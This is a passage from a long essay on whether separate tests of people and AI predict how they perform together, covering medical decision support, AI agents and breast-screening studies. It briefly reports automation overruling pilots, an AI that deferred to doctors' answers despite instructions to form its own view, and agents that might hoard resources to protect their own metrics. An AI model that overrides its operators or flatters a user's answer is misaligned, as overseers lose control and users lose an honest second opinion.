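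The Norwegian results weaken the case that AI erodes skill, but they don't refute the Polish finding. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio after AI runs from 0.76 to 1.12, so a moderate loss remains possible. The measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, where a loss of attention might show first. In the last phase, the Norwegian doctors had no AI at all, while the Polish doctors were working without it during a period when their centres used it routinely. People may look less carefully when they are used to having help than when they know it is no longer available.

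*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even reports better results in later colonoscopies among trainees who had learned with AI, though the study included only six doctors. The effect on skill may well depend on whether people use AI to learn a task or to stop paying attention to it. Neither larger study shows the effects of years of use, and a loss of skill would probably affect a hospital most during a long failure of the AI system.

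### Capable machines in the wrong situation

In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (2025), Woods makes a different argument, which would hold even if everybody's skills stayed intact. He takes up the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines. Such a machine acts correctly according to its model of the world, but cannot detect when that model no longer matches the actual world. More capable machines still have this problem, and Woods argues that the consequences are larger because people give them more authority.

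He supports this with a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. They found that automation could counteract or overrule pilots who were trying to fix a problem. One automated system could also hide another's fault by compensating for it, until the aircraft was in an unusual state that was harder to recover from. Because systems were connected, backup equipment sometimes failed along with the equipment it was backing up, like the engines in the ash cloud. Pilots could be unsure which system had authority over what. They often played the central part in recovery by changing which automation was active.

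The cases show that these things happen, but not how often, because a set of incidents leaves out flights on which automation solved a problem. Aircraft automation is also quite different from the AI agents in Woods's title. An autopilot follows rules that engineers wrote for expected conditions, whereas an agent can at least consider whether it has misunderstood the situation.

### Could the agent do the adapting itself?

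By 2026, AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser) can carry out long tasks and change their plans when something fails. This challenges the idea that adaptivity can't be found by testing components. An agent that writes a new program when the old one stops working produces a response that nobody listed for it. It can also do many different jobs, so it has Emery's redundancy of functions within a single component. When work piles up, its owner can run more copies without having to train novices on the job, as a ship's navigation team must.

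The *Palau* is a good test of this argument. Its crew took a long time to notice that they had left deviation out of their calculations. An agent with ordinary knowledge of navigation and access to the ship's tables would probably have included it from the start, and would have done the arithmetic easily. The crew would not have needed the elaborate social process that Hutchins recorded, and someone who had tested the agent beforehand with a simulated gyrocompass failure could have predicted this.

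So the middle form of the thesis is weaker wherever an agent takes over work that people used to coordinate. In Simon's terms, strong interactions that used to occur between components now occur inside one. This argument works best for tasks like repairing a program, where the agent has the files, the tools, permission to change the code and a way to check the result. Testing the agent under altered conditions could then reveal most of what matters about the system's adaptivity.

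An ambulance service is different because other people control much of what the agent would need. If the agent can devise twenty good plans but has permission to carry out only three, it has three responses by Ashby's count, plus any others it can persuade someone to approve. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025), in *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, likewise argue that detecting a problem has limited value to an organisation if nobody has the authority to pause the system or redirect a case. The service could give the agent more authority, but the agent's mistakes could then do more harm before anyone stopped it. How much authority it should have therefore depends partly on how quickly someone else can notice and reverse those mistakes.

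An agent's ability to adapt is also limited by the information it receives. If a blocked road and a clear one produce the same data, better planning will not lead the agent to treat them differently. A good agent might ask the driver, but how well it adapts then depends on whether the driver has time to answer. Naikar and colleagues expect people and machines each to keep noticing things that the other can't. This seems likely to remain true of golf courses for a while, though cameras and sensors may narrow the gap.

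The agent also can't add ambulances. More copies of it would relieve a shortage of dispatchers, and better plans might save some journeys, but once every vehicle is busy, the service needs help from its neighbours. If the neighbours use agents too, each may refuse to lend a vehicle in order to protect its own response times, as the hospital ward protected its beds. Agents that adjust their plans every few seconds could also move a service towards Rasmussen's safety boundary faster than people would, if their instructions reward speed and nobody measures the risk.

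Copies of one model are also likely to share the same blind spots, and they may all depend on the same computers. Woods cites the failure of Amazon's cloud service on 20 October 2025, when a breakdown in one place disrupted many seemingly unrelated services.

Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations*, imagine an automated port that loses contact with its remote supervisors while several container ships are approaching. An AI that waits will cause congestion, while one that follows the old schedule may ignore worsening weather or a ship with an emergency. Jacobsen and colleagues suggest letting the AI take over temporarily, so that it can change the docking order and reroute ships.

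This would add to the port's room to adapt only if someone had arranged it beforehand. The AI needs permission to put one company's ship ahead of another's, and it may be missing the latest weather report. When contact returns, the supervisors need to know what the AI changed and which decisions it was unsure about. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore propose a gradual handover, with a record that people can question and correct. Their port is a thought experiment, so we don't yet know whether supervisors could absorb such a record while ships are waiting.

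The supervisors also have to be able to run the port once they have it back. Liu and colleagues warn that a team can look well coordinated while every difficult case goes to the same specialist, which leaves it fragile. A very capable agent could easily become that specialist. Liu and colleagues recommend that staff rehearse working when the AI is unavailable or its output is poor. At the port, people would sometimes have to schedule the ships themselves on days when the agent could have done it better.

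## Can separate tests of people and AI predict how they will decide together?

When one person takes advice from one AI, a short formula shows what separate tests of the two leave out. A doctor makes a diagnosis, reads the AI's diagnosis and then settles on one of them. If both are right, the final answer is right, and if both are wrong, so is the final answer. The doctor's choice makes a difference only when exactly one of them is right. The share of cases that the team gets right is therefore

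*T* = *b* + *m* × *p* + *h* × *q*.

Here *b* is the share of cases that both get right, *m* the share only the machine gets right, and *h* the share only the human gets right. *p* is the chance that the doctor accepts correct advice after making a mistake, and *q* is the chance that the doctor rejects wrong advice after getting the case right. Together, *p* and *q* describe the doctor's reliance, the pattern of when people accept or reject an AI's advice.

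In an invented example, a hospital is choosing between two AIs for a doctor who is right on 80 cases out of 100.

| | AI A | AI B |
|---|---|---|
| AI right when working alone | 90 | 85 |
| Both right | 74 | 68 |
| Only the AI right | 16 | 17 |
| Only the doctor right | 6 | 12 |
| Neither right | 4 | 3 |
| Chance of accepting correct advice (*p*) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chance of rejecting wrong advice (*q*) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
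| Team right | 85 | 92.4 |

With A, the team gets 74 + 8 + 3 = 85 cases right, which is worse than A alone. With B, the less accurate AI, it gets 68 + 13.6 + 10.8 = 92.4, which is better than either B or the doctor alone. A doctor who judged A's advice as accurately as B's would get 92.2 with A, so almost all of the difference between the teams comes from reliance. Perhaps B gives reasons that are easy to check, or makes mistakes that look odd to a doctor.

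Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, similarly suggest that a slightly less accurate AI could lead to better decisions if it helped people understand and trust it. But trust alone wouldn't be enough, because a doctor who simply trusts the AI more will accept more of both its correct and its wrong advice, so *p* will rise and *q* will fall.

If a hospital tested the doctor and AI A on the same 100 cases, it would know all four counts, but it could conclude only that the team would get between 74 and 96 right. To narrow this range, it would have to watch the doctor using the AI. We would expect this if the middle form of the adaptivity thesis were true. But once the hospital has measured *p* and *q*, it can calculate the team's score, so the example doesn't support the strong form.

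### When people have to describe the problem

The formula treats the AI's answer as fixed, but a chatbot's answer depends on what someone tells it. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and asked what the underlying condition might be and what to do about it. They randomly assigned each person to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source.

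Working alone, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and the right course of action in 56.3 per cent on average. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2 per cent. They did no better than the control group, although someone who had seen only the models' scores would have expected the models to help a great deal.

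The study used 2024 models, and its participants were reading about someone else's symptoms. Today's models may be better at asking for missing facts, which would narrow the gap. Still, because participants were randomly assigned, the study is strong evidence that an AI can score very high when tested alone without benefiting its users.

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested more directly whether separate scores for people and AI predict their joint scores. They took 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from a standard test for language models. For each question, they measured how often people were right alone, how often GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b were right alone, and how often people were right after talking to one of the models.

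The two models scored 25 percentage points apart on average when tested alone. The gap shrank to 9 points when people used them, and to 5 points when people had already tried the question themselves. A buyer who saw the joint scores might reasonably prefer the cheaper model.

Chang and colleagues then tried to predict the joint score on each question from the two separate scores. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.63 for people who went straight to the AI and 0.55 for those who tried the question first, so the separate tests accounted for about 40 and 30 per cent of the variation between questions. Some of the rest is noise, because only a few people answered each question with each model, but noise can't explain most of it. If people with an AI had been right exactly as often as the AI alone, noise would have lowered the correlation between those two scores only to about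 0.9, and it was about 0.45.

On some questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 of its solo attempts, conversations with a person still ended in the person giving the wrong answer. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in only 36 per cent of these conversations, so most of these people had not rejected good advice. In the other conversations it had given a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the person had asked a slightly different question or left out a necessary fact.

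This means that *b* and *m* also have to come from real conversations. An AI's accuracy depends partly on who is asking, much as a sailor's skill depends partly on who has been correcting his mistakes. The person asking can also improve the AI's accuracy. On questions that a model almost never got right alone, some people reached the right answer with it, and in nearly half of those conversations the model had supplied that answer.

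### Better models and worse teams

Researchers had questioned the link between an AI's accuracy and a team's performance before chatbots became common. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who has learned to trust an AI's predictions about elderly patients. The developer then replaces the AI with a version that is right 98 per cent of the time instead of 95, but the new version's mistakes are about elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps trusting its predictions about them.

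They tested the idea with a game in which online workers decided whether objects were defective. An AI called Marvin gave advice that was right 80 per cent of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. A player who didn't trust Marvin could instead get the right answer from a computer, without gaining or losing money. Marvin's mistakes followed a pattern, such as failing on every blue square, and players had to discover it from their results. Halfway through 150 rounds, some players got an improved Marvin that was right 85 per cent of the time.

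A player who knows exactly when the 80 per cent accurate Marvin fails earns an average of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per round. If all of the new Marvin's mistakes fall on objects that the player has learned to trust, the player still accepts advice on 80 per cent of the objects, but Marvin is now right on 65 per cent and wrong on 15 per cent. The player's average earnings fall to 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per round, even though the new Marvin makes fewer mistakes overall.

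The real effect was smaller, but it went in the same direction. Players whose updated Marvin made new kinds of mistakes did worse than players who had no update, while those whose Marvin only lost some of its old mistakes did better. The players whose Marvin made new kinds of mistakes eventually learned the new pattern. This is one of the few experiments on AI advice that measure adaptivity and not just accuracy, because the researchers changed a component partway through and watched people adjust. Players in the game got feedback immediately after every decision. A doctor may wait weeks to find out that a diagnosis was wrong, or never find out, and would probably take much longer to adjust.

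A second paper, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, proposed training AIs for the team's benefit. Its model assumes a user who accepts advice when the AI is confident enough and otherwise solves the case personally, at some cost in effort. If a correct decision is worth 1, a mistake costs *β*, solving a case costs *λ*, and the user solves cases correctly with probability *a*, a rational user accepts advice when the AI's confidence is at least

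*a* − *λ*/(1 + *β*).

For a user who never makes mistakes, with *λ* = 0.5 and *β* = 1, the threshold is 0.75. The AI's accuracy on cases below the threshold doesn't matter, because the user will solve them anyway. A developer could therefore give up some accuracy on those cases to make the AI both confident and correct on more of the others.

Bansal and colleagues show that the most accurate AI need not be the best teammate, but their evidence that their training method produces a better one in practice is weak. On an artificial dataset designed to illustrate the point, a simple classifier lost 16.5 points of accuracy, yet the team's average payoff rose from 0.593 to 0.654. On all four real datasets, which covered credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital, the method lowered the actual payoff. It usually raised only the expected payoff, which they calculated from the AI's stated confidence.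 The users were also simulated.

### Hundreds of experiments

Any single experiment could have an unusual task or an unusually poor AI, so *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.23).

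People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust advice about it.

One of their examples makes this plausible. Researchers used the same design and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent. If people's errors and the AI's were independent, the formula implies that people chose the right side in about 60 per cent of their disagreements with the AI over hotel reviews and about 86 per cent over birds.

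But part of the pattern follows from who has the last word. People made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems in this analysis. Someone who ignores all advice will match the better partner if that partner is the person, and fall well short if it is the AI. In terms of the formula, the team beats the person if

*m* × *p* > *h* × (1 − *q*),

so that the advice rescues more cases than it spoils. It beats the AI if

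*h* × *q* > *m* × (1 − *p*),

so that the person catches more of the AI's mistakes than they throw away correct answers. The better the AI is compared with the person, the larger *m* is relative to *h*, and the harder the second condition is to meet.

The analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI that classify or predict. In October 2026, the same researchers published a version for generative AI, which writes text and makes images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). They used AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the numbers, and they will keep adding new studies. The new version covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers so far, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

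People with generative AI show much the same pattern. They did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. It also rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never measured the AI alone. The remaining comparisons can't show whether the people added anything to what the AI could do by itself.

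The researchers checked their agents' work on small samples of papers, so some errors have probably got through. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, and many of the models in it must be older than the ones people use now. The studies vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace.

These results count partly against the middle form of the thesis. Someone who knew only that the AI was better than the person could have guessed that the team would usually score between them. Separate tests predict the direction of the result fairly well but its size poorly, and a hospital needs to know both before it pays for the system.

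### What doctors do with correct and incorrect advice

An experiment from August 2026 provides real numbers for the whole formula. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians who treat skin conditions each answer 16 multiple-choice questions. The physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA with passages from guidelines and a textbook, judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could change their own.

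The 736 decisions divide up as follows.

| Before the physician saw the advice | Decisions | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 473 | 467 |
| Only CORA right | 171 | 110 |
| Only the physician right | 48 | 31 |
| Neither right | 44 | 0 |

The physicians were right on 70.8 per cent of the decisions alone and 82.6 per cent with CORA. CORA itself was right on 87.5 per cent. When the physicians were wrong and CORA was right, they accepted its advice 64.3 per cent of the time (*p*). They resisted wrong advice 64.6 per cent of the time (*q*). With these values, the formula gives 83.4 per cent. This is slightly above the observed 82.6 per cent because, in six decisions, a physician and CORA were both right and the physician then switched to a wrong answer.

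This close match isn't a successful prediction, because *p* and *q* come from the same decisions. But it does show how much the separate tests left undetermined. With the same 736 pairs of answers, the team could have scored anywhere from 64 per cent, if physicians had made the wrong choice in every disagreement, to 94 per cent, if they had always made the right one. The physicians scored lower than CORA because they caught 31 of its mistakes but rejected 61 of its correct answers.

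The physicians also relied on CORA more when they judged that at least one passage supported its answer. In those cases they accepted correct advice 76.9 per cent of the time, compared with 34.0 per cent otherwise, but they resisted wrong advice only 34.8 per cent of the time, compared with 92.0 per cent otherwise. A passage can be about the right disease without containing the fact needed to answer the question, and the physicians did not reliably notice when that fact was missing.

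The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not choose at random which answers would seem well supported. No group reconsidered its decisions without help, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second try. But the results suggest that a hospital couldn't measure a doctor's reliance once and assume it would stay the same after someone redesigned the screen.

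CORA ran on an open model, Llama 4 Scout, that a clinic could install on its own computers. Chanda and colleagues also tried the system with GPT-5, which correctly answered 93.0 per cent of a larger set of such questions. A stronger model leaves physicians fewer mistakes to catch, though they might also become less alert to the ones that remain.

A randomised trial by Goh and colleagues found that doctors with access to GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than doctors with their usual resources, although the model did well alone. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) then tried to improve how doctors and AI work together. They instructed GPT-4 to compare its own diagnosis with the doctor's, point out where the two differed and criticise both. They randomly assigned 70 doctors to see the AI's opinion first or to give their own first.

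Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent on average. Those who gave their own opinion first scored 82 per cent, up from 75 per cent before they consulted the AI, so a better way of working together probably helped. Neither group differed significantly from the AI alone, which scored 87 per cent, but that figure came from only 30 of the AI's answers, too few to show that the doctors had matched it.

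The transcripts also suggested that when the AI had already seen the doctor's answers, it did not form its own view, despite instructions to do so. Such an AI will tend to repeat the doctor's mistakes. It may look just as accurate when tested alone but be less useful as a second opinion.

### Why confidence isn't enough

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that following whichever partner is more confident can fail even if both partners are perfectly calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 90 per cent chance happen 90 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other percentage.

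The following example, which is much simpler than their proof, has two calibrated forecasters who predict whether it will rain on 15 days.

| Days | First forecaster's chance of rain | Second forecaster's chance of rain | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 90% | Rain |
| 1 | 90% | 40% | Dry |
| 1 | 40% | 90% | Dry |
| 4 | 40% | 40% | Rain on 2 days |

Two forecasters each give a chance of rain for the same 15 days. Each says 90 per cent on ten days, and it rains on nine of them. Each says 40 per cent on the other five, and it rains on two. If each predicts rain whenever the chance is above a half, each is right on 12 days. They disagree on two days, and both days are dry. Someone who follows the more confident forecaster will predict rain on both, and will be right on only 11 of the 15 days. Averaging the two percentages gives the same result.

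Peng and colleagues proved that any fixed rule for turning calibrated forecasts into an answer to a yes-or-no question will, in some situations, do worse than the least accurate forecaster, unless it always follows the same forecaster except when another is completely certain. Switching is safe in that case because a calibrated forecaster who is certain is never wrong.

The theorem doesn't show how common the bad situations are, and many rules work well most of the time. Someone with a joint record of the forecasts would know that it stays dry when the forecasters disagree, and could be right on 13 of the 15 days. The separate records don't contain that information. Peng and colleagues therefore say that a guarantee requires either independent errors or data on how the partners' answers go together. They also cite a result by Donahue and colleagues that a combination can beat both partners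 exactly when each has an advantage on some cases. A single average score for each partner can't show whether such cases exist.

### Should a strong enough AI decide alone?

If the AI is better alone than with a person, the hospital could let it decide alone. Much of the evidence suggests that it is better alone. In percentages, the AI alone scored highest in three of these four comparisons.

| Task | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
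|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55 | 69 | 73 |
| Bird pictures | 81 | 90 | 73 |
| Diagnosis (Everett and colleagues) | 75 | 82 to 85 | 87 |
| Skin conditions (Chanda and colleagues) | 70.8 | 82.6 | 87.5 |

In *RareLens* (2026), an evaluation of a model for rare diseases, physicians also performed substantially better with the model's help, but not as well as the model alone.

This argument gets stronger as AI improves. Suppose an AI is right on 97 cases out of 100 and a doctor on 80, with 78 that both get right, 19 that only the AI gets right and 2 that only the doctor gets right. Even if the doctor corrected the AI's mistakes in both of those 2 cases, they would have to accept its answer in more than 17 of the 19 for the pair to beat the AI alone. With the level of reliance that Chanda and colleagues measured, the pair would get about 91.5 cases right, over five fewer than the AI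 alone.

*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* takes the opposite position, that the relevant question is whether physicians do better with AI than without it. That is the right comparison where the law or a hospital's rules require a doctor to decide, and the first two columns of the table show that physicians clearly do better with AI. But those columns can't show that the doctor should stay involved where the rules allow a choice, because for that, physicians with AI (the second column) have to do better than AI alone (the third).

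The third column has problems too, because in the medical experiments the AI working alone received a complete written question or case that someone else had prepared. The models in Bean and colleagues' study also received prepared cases, and their advantage disappeared when ordinary people had to describe the problem. The AI can't do without the people in that study, since they are the ones who know the symptoms. The results support giving people a better way to consult the AI, but provide little evidence about whether it should act without them.

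Newer research is starting to remove this advantage. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), physicians, a specialised medical AI and four recent general models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had to question simulated patients before reaching a diagnosis. This is a much fairer test of whether an AI could run a consultation alone. But the study didn't test physicians working with an AI, so it can't show what a team would do.

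Another objection is that the AI may not keep getting 97 cases right. Suppose a new disease or a change in the hospital's records reduces it to 60, with 50 cases that both get right, 10 that only the AI gets right and 30 that only the doctor gets right. With the same reliance as before, the team gets about 76 right, 16 more than the AI alone. If every mistake is equally serious, the disruption would have to last about a quarter of the time for this gain to make up for the extra mistakes that involving the doctor causes on ordinary days. A hospital might do better to let the AI decide and have people watch for signs that conditions have changed. This would work only if they noticed quickly and could still do the job themselves.

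Another possibility is to divide the cases between AI and clinicians. At a meeting covered by *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, the radiology researcher Pranav Rajpurkar described a study of 227 radiologists. The AI was more accurate than most of them, but its advice did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave it too little weight. He proposed letting the AI handle the cases it is confident about and leaving the rest to clinicians, who would see its advice only when they were unsure. *AutoAnalysis* gives this some support, since teams did better in experiments where people and AI did different parts of the work. But those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

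When a doctor and an AI divide the cases between them, nobody has to judge the AI's advice on the cases it handles, so reliance matters less and separate tests become more useful. But each has to be tested on the cases it would handle. Suppose an AI is confident about 80 cases out of 100 and gets 78 of them right, and would get 12 of the other 20 right. Working alone, it would get 90 right. If the doctor takes the other 20 and gets 16 right, the total rises to 94. If those cases are also difficult for doctors and the doctor gets only 11 right, the total falls to 89. A hospital that knew only the doctor's average score on all 100 cases could not predict which total to expect.

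## What happens when a well-tested AI tool enters a working organisation?

In most experiments on AI advice, the advice arrives on time and the person reads it. In a busy clinic, the patient may already have left, or the clinician may have got used to closing the pop-up unread. Suppose that clinicians make an error in a share *e* of visits, and that an AI detects a share *d* of those errors. If *s* is the chance that the clinician sees the warning in time, and *f* the chance that they then fix the error, the tool prevents errors in a share

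*e* × *d* × *s* × *f*

of visits. With invented values of 0.3, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, that is 6 visits in 100. A better model that detected 90 per cent of errors would raise this only to 6.75, whereas showing clinicians 90 per cent of the warnings in time would raise it to 10.8. Component evaluation usually measures only *d*. The formula also leaves out any new errors that wrong warnings cause.

### A second opinion in Nairobi

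Penda Health runs a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mostly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. In February 2024 it introduced AI Consult, a language model that generated comments on a visit when the clinician clicked a button in the patient's record. According to *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns*, clinicians used it in 21.7 per cent of 258,106 visits over eight months, though use rose from 4 to 47 per cent.

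Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 records in which this early version had given advice. Its patient management advice agreed with local guidelines in 99 per cent of cases, yet clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62 per cent. The reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 records, and 67 of these ended up in the final notes. In 118 records, the tool helped a clinician completely remove a risk from their own first draft. Someone who knew only the 99 per cent figure would have expected a much better balance of benefit and harm.

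Penda rebuilt the tool to run automatically whenever a clinician finished typing in an important part of the record. It showed a green tick if all was well, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red pop-up, which the clinician had to acknowledge, for a serious one. Without the green tick, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first ran the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back.

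Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied this version in 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to it. The study compared 20,589 visits to 57 clinicians with AI Consult and 18,990 visits to 49 clinicians without it (the abstract gives a slightly higher total of 39,849). A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which group a visit came from, rated the notes from 5,666 visits.

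In the main part of the study, clinicians with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29 per cent of visits and treatment errors from about 57 to 49 per cent. In the first month, when clinicians had some training but no continuing encouragement, the reductions were mostly smaller.

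| Type of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction after active support began |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The model was GPT-4o throughout. Penda also ran the tool silently for the clinicians without access and counted the warnings they would have received, which helped it see part of what had gone wrong. At the start, 35 to 40 per cent of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved. Penda's staff thought the warnings were generally good, so clinicians were either missing or ignoring them.

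Watching people at work revealed some reasons. The tool had slowed down because so many clinicians were using it at once, so engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so managers coached them to write during the visit. Each clinic also had a respected colleague who promoted the tool, and clinicians learned how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with a red warning fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with access to the tool and stayed at 40 per cent among those without it.

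Part of this fall came from clinicians with the tool learning to avoid some mistakes before it could warn them. The share of their visits in which the first check was red dropped from 45 to 35 per cent.

These results support the idea that the work around a tool can matter as much as the tool, but they don't isolate the effect of the coaching. Penda also improved the model's instructions and speed during the first month, and clinicians had more practice later. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two periods about 7 per cent of the time for treatment errors and 18 per cent for diagnosis. The fall in unresolved warnings is clearer, though managers were also praising people for reducing them.

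The physicians judged notes rather than patients, and AI Consult encouraged longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in how the notes were written. A typical visit also took longer with the tool, 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Korom and colleagues also report the death of an infant who came in during the first month with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult had produced several red warnings that advised giving oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. Red warnings did not appear reliably on clinicians' screens at the time, and nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen them. In a test of the model alone, its output on this case would have counted as a success.

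### Better notes and the same recovery

Four days after that study ended, a randomised trial began in 16 Penda clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They measured treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, an unplanned move to more advanced care, and harm from a missed diagnosis.

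Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) whose clinicians had AI Consult and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the trial did not show that patients benefited, because the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher.

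Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and confirmed that the records had improved, giving better ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians with the tool. They also examined 1,000 red warnings and judged 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. But clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 of the 1,000 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 284.

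The trial offered clinicians no extra incentives to use the tool, so they may have had less encouragement than in the earlier study. Many of the clinicians without access had probably used AI Consult a few weeks before, and anything they had learned from it would make the two groups more alike. The trial was also designed to detect a fall in failures from 2 to 1 per cent, so it was too small to detect a modest benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, estimates in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

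The two Penda studies together suggest another term for the formula, the chance that an error would have harmed the patient. In the first study, physicians found treatment errors in about half of visits, but in the second, treatment failed for only about one patient in fifty. Most of those errors must therefore do no harm that shows up within two weeks. They may still matter later, for example by encouraging resistance to antibiotics, but a hospital can't assume that reducing errors in the notes will make patients healthier.

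### Two attempts at breast screening

In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms (breast X-rays). The evidence for it came from tests on stored images. In one study, published in 2000, the software marked 89 of 115 cancers that radiologists had missed and that a panel later thought worth investigating. Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, began paying extra for CAD, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on about three quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

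Studies found little benefit from CAD in practice. Joshua Fenton and colleagues reported in 2007 that when clinics introduced CAD, radiologists recalled more healthy women and performed about 20 per cent more biopsies, but the number of cancers they found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues compared more than 600,000 later mammograms and reported that radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 both with and without CAD.

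The reader test in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* helps explain why. Nineteen radiologists read the earlier mammograms of 120 women, 31 of whom had developed cancer after a screening that found nothing. With CAD, the radiologists recognised the cancer in 42.1 per cent of readings, up from 32.2 per cent without it, but they also recalled healthy women in 23.9 per cent of readings, up from 16.9 per cent. The software had marked something on the images of 73 of the 89 healthy women.

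Because a quarter of the women in this test had cancer, CAD falsely marked fewer than five women for each cancer it marked. In ordinary screening, perhaps 5 women in 1,000 have cancer. If CAD marked the same share of healthy women there, it would mark about 816 of the 995, or more than 160 for each cancer even if it found all five. A radiologist who sees that many false marks will probably start dismissing marks, including some correct ones.

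CAD may also have made some radiologists less careful with the rest of the image. In the study by Lehman and colleagues, 107 radiologists read mammograms both with and without CAD, and they found a smaller share of the cancers when they used it. The mammograms were not randomly assigned, so the difference could have other causes. CAD did better when it replaced a second reader. In a British trial led by Fiona Gilbert and published in 2008, one reader with CAD found 198 of 227 cancers and two readers without it found 199, although the single reader recalled slightly more women.

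European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested a new way of organising this work around a modern AI system called Transpara. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read the roughly one in ten that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images with higher scores. Radiologists were instructed to look at these marks only after completing their own reading, and to recall the women in the top 1 per cent of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

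The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the double-reading group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. The rate of false alarms was almost the same in both groups, although radiologists made 44 per cent fewer readings in the AI group.

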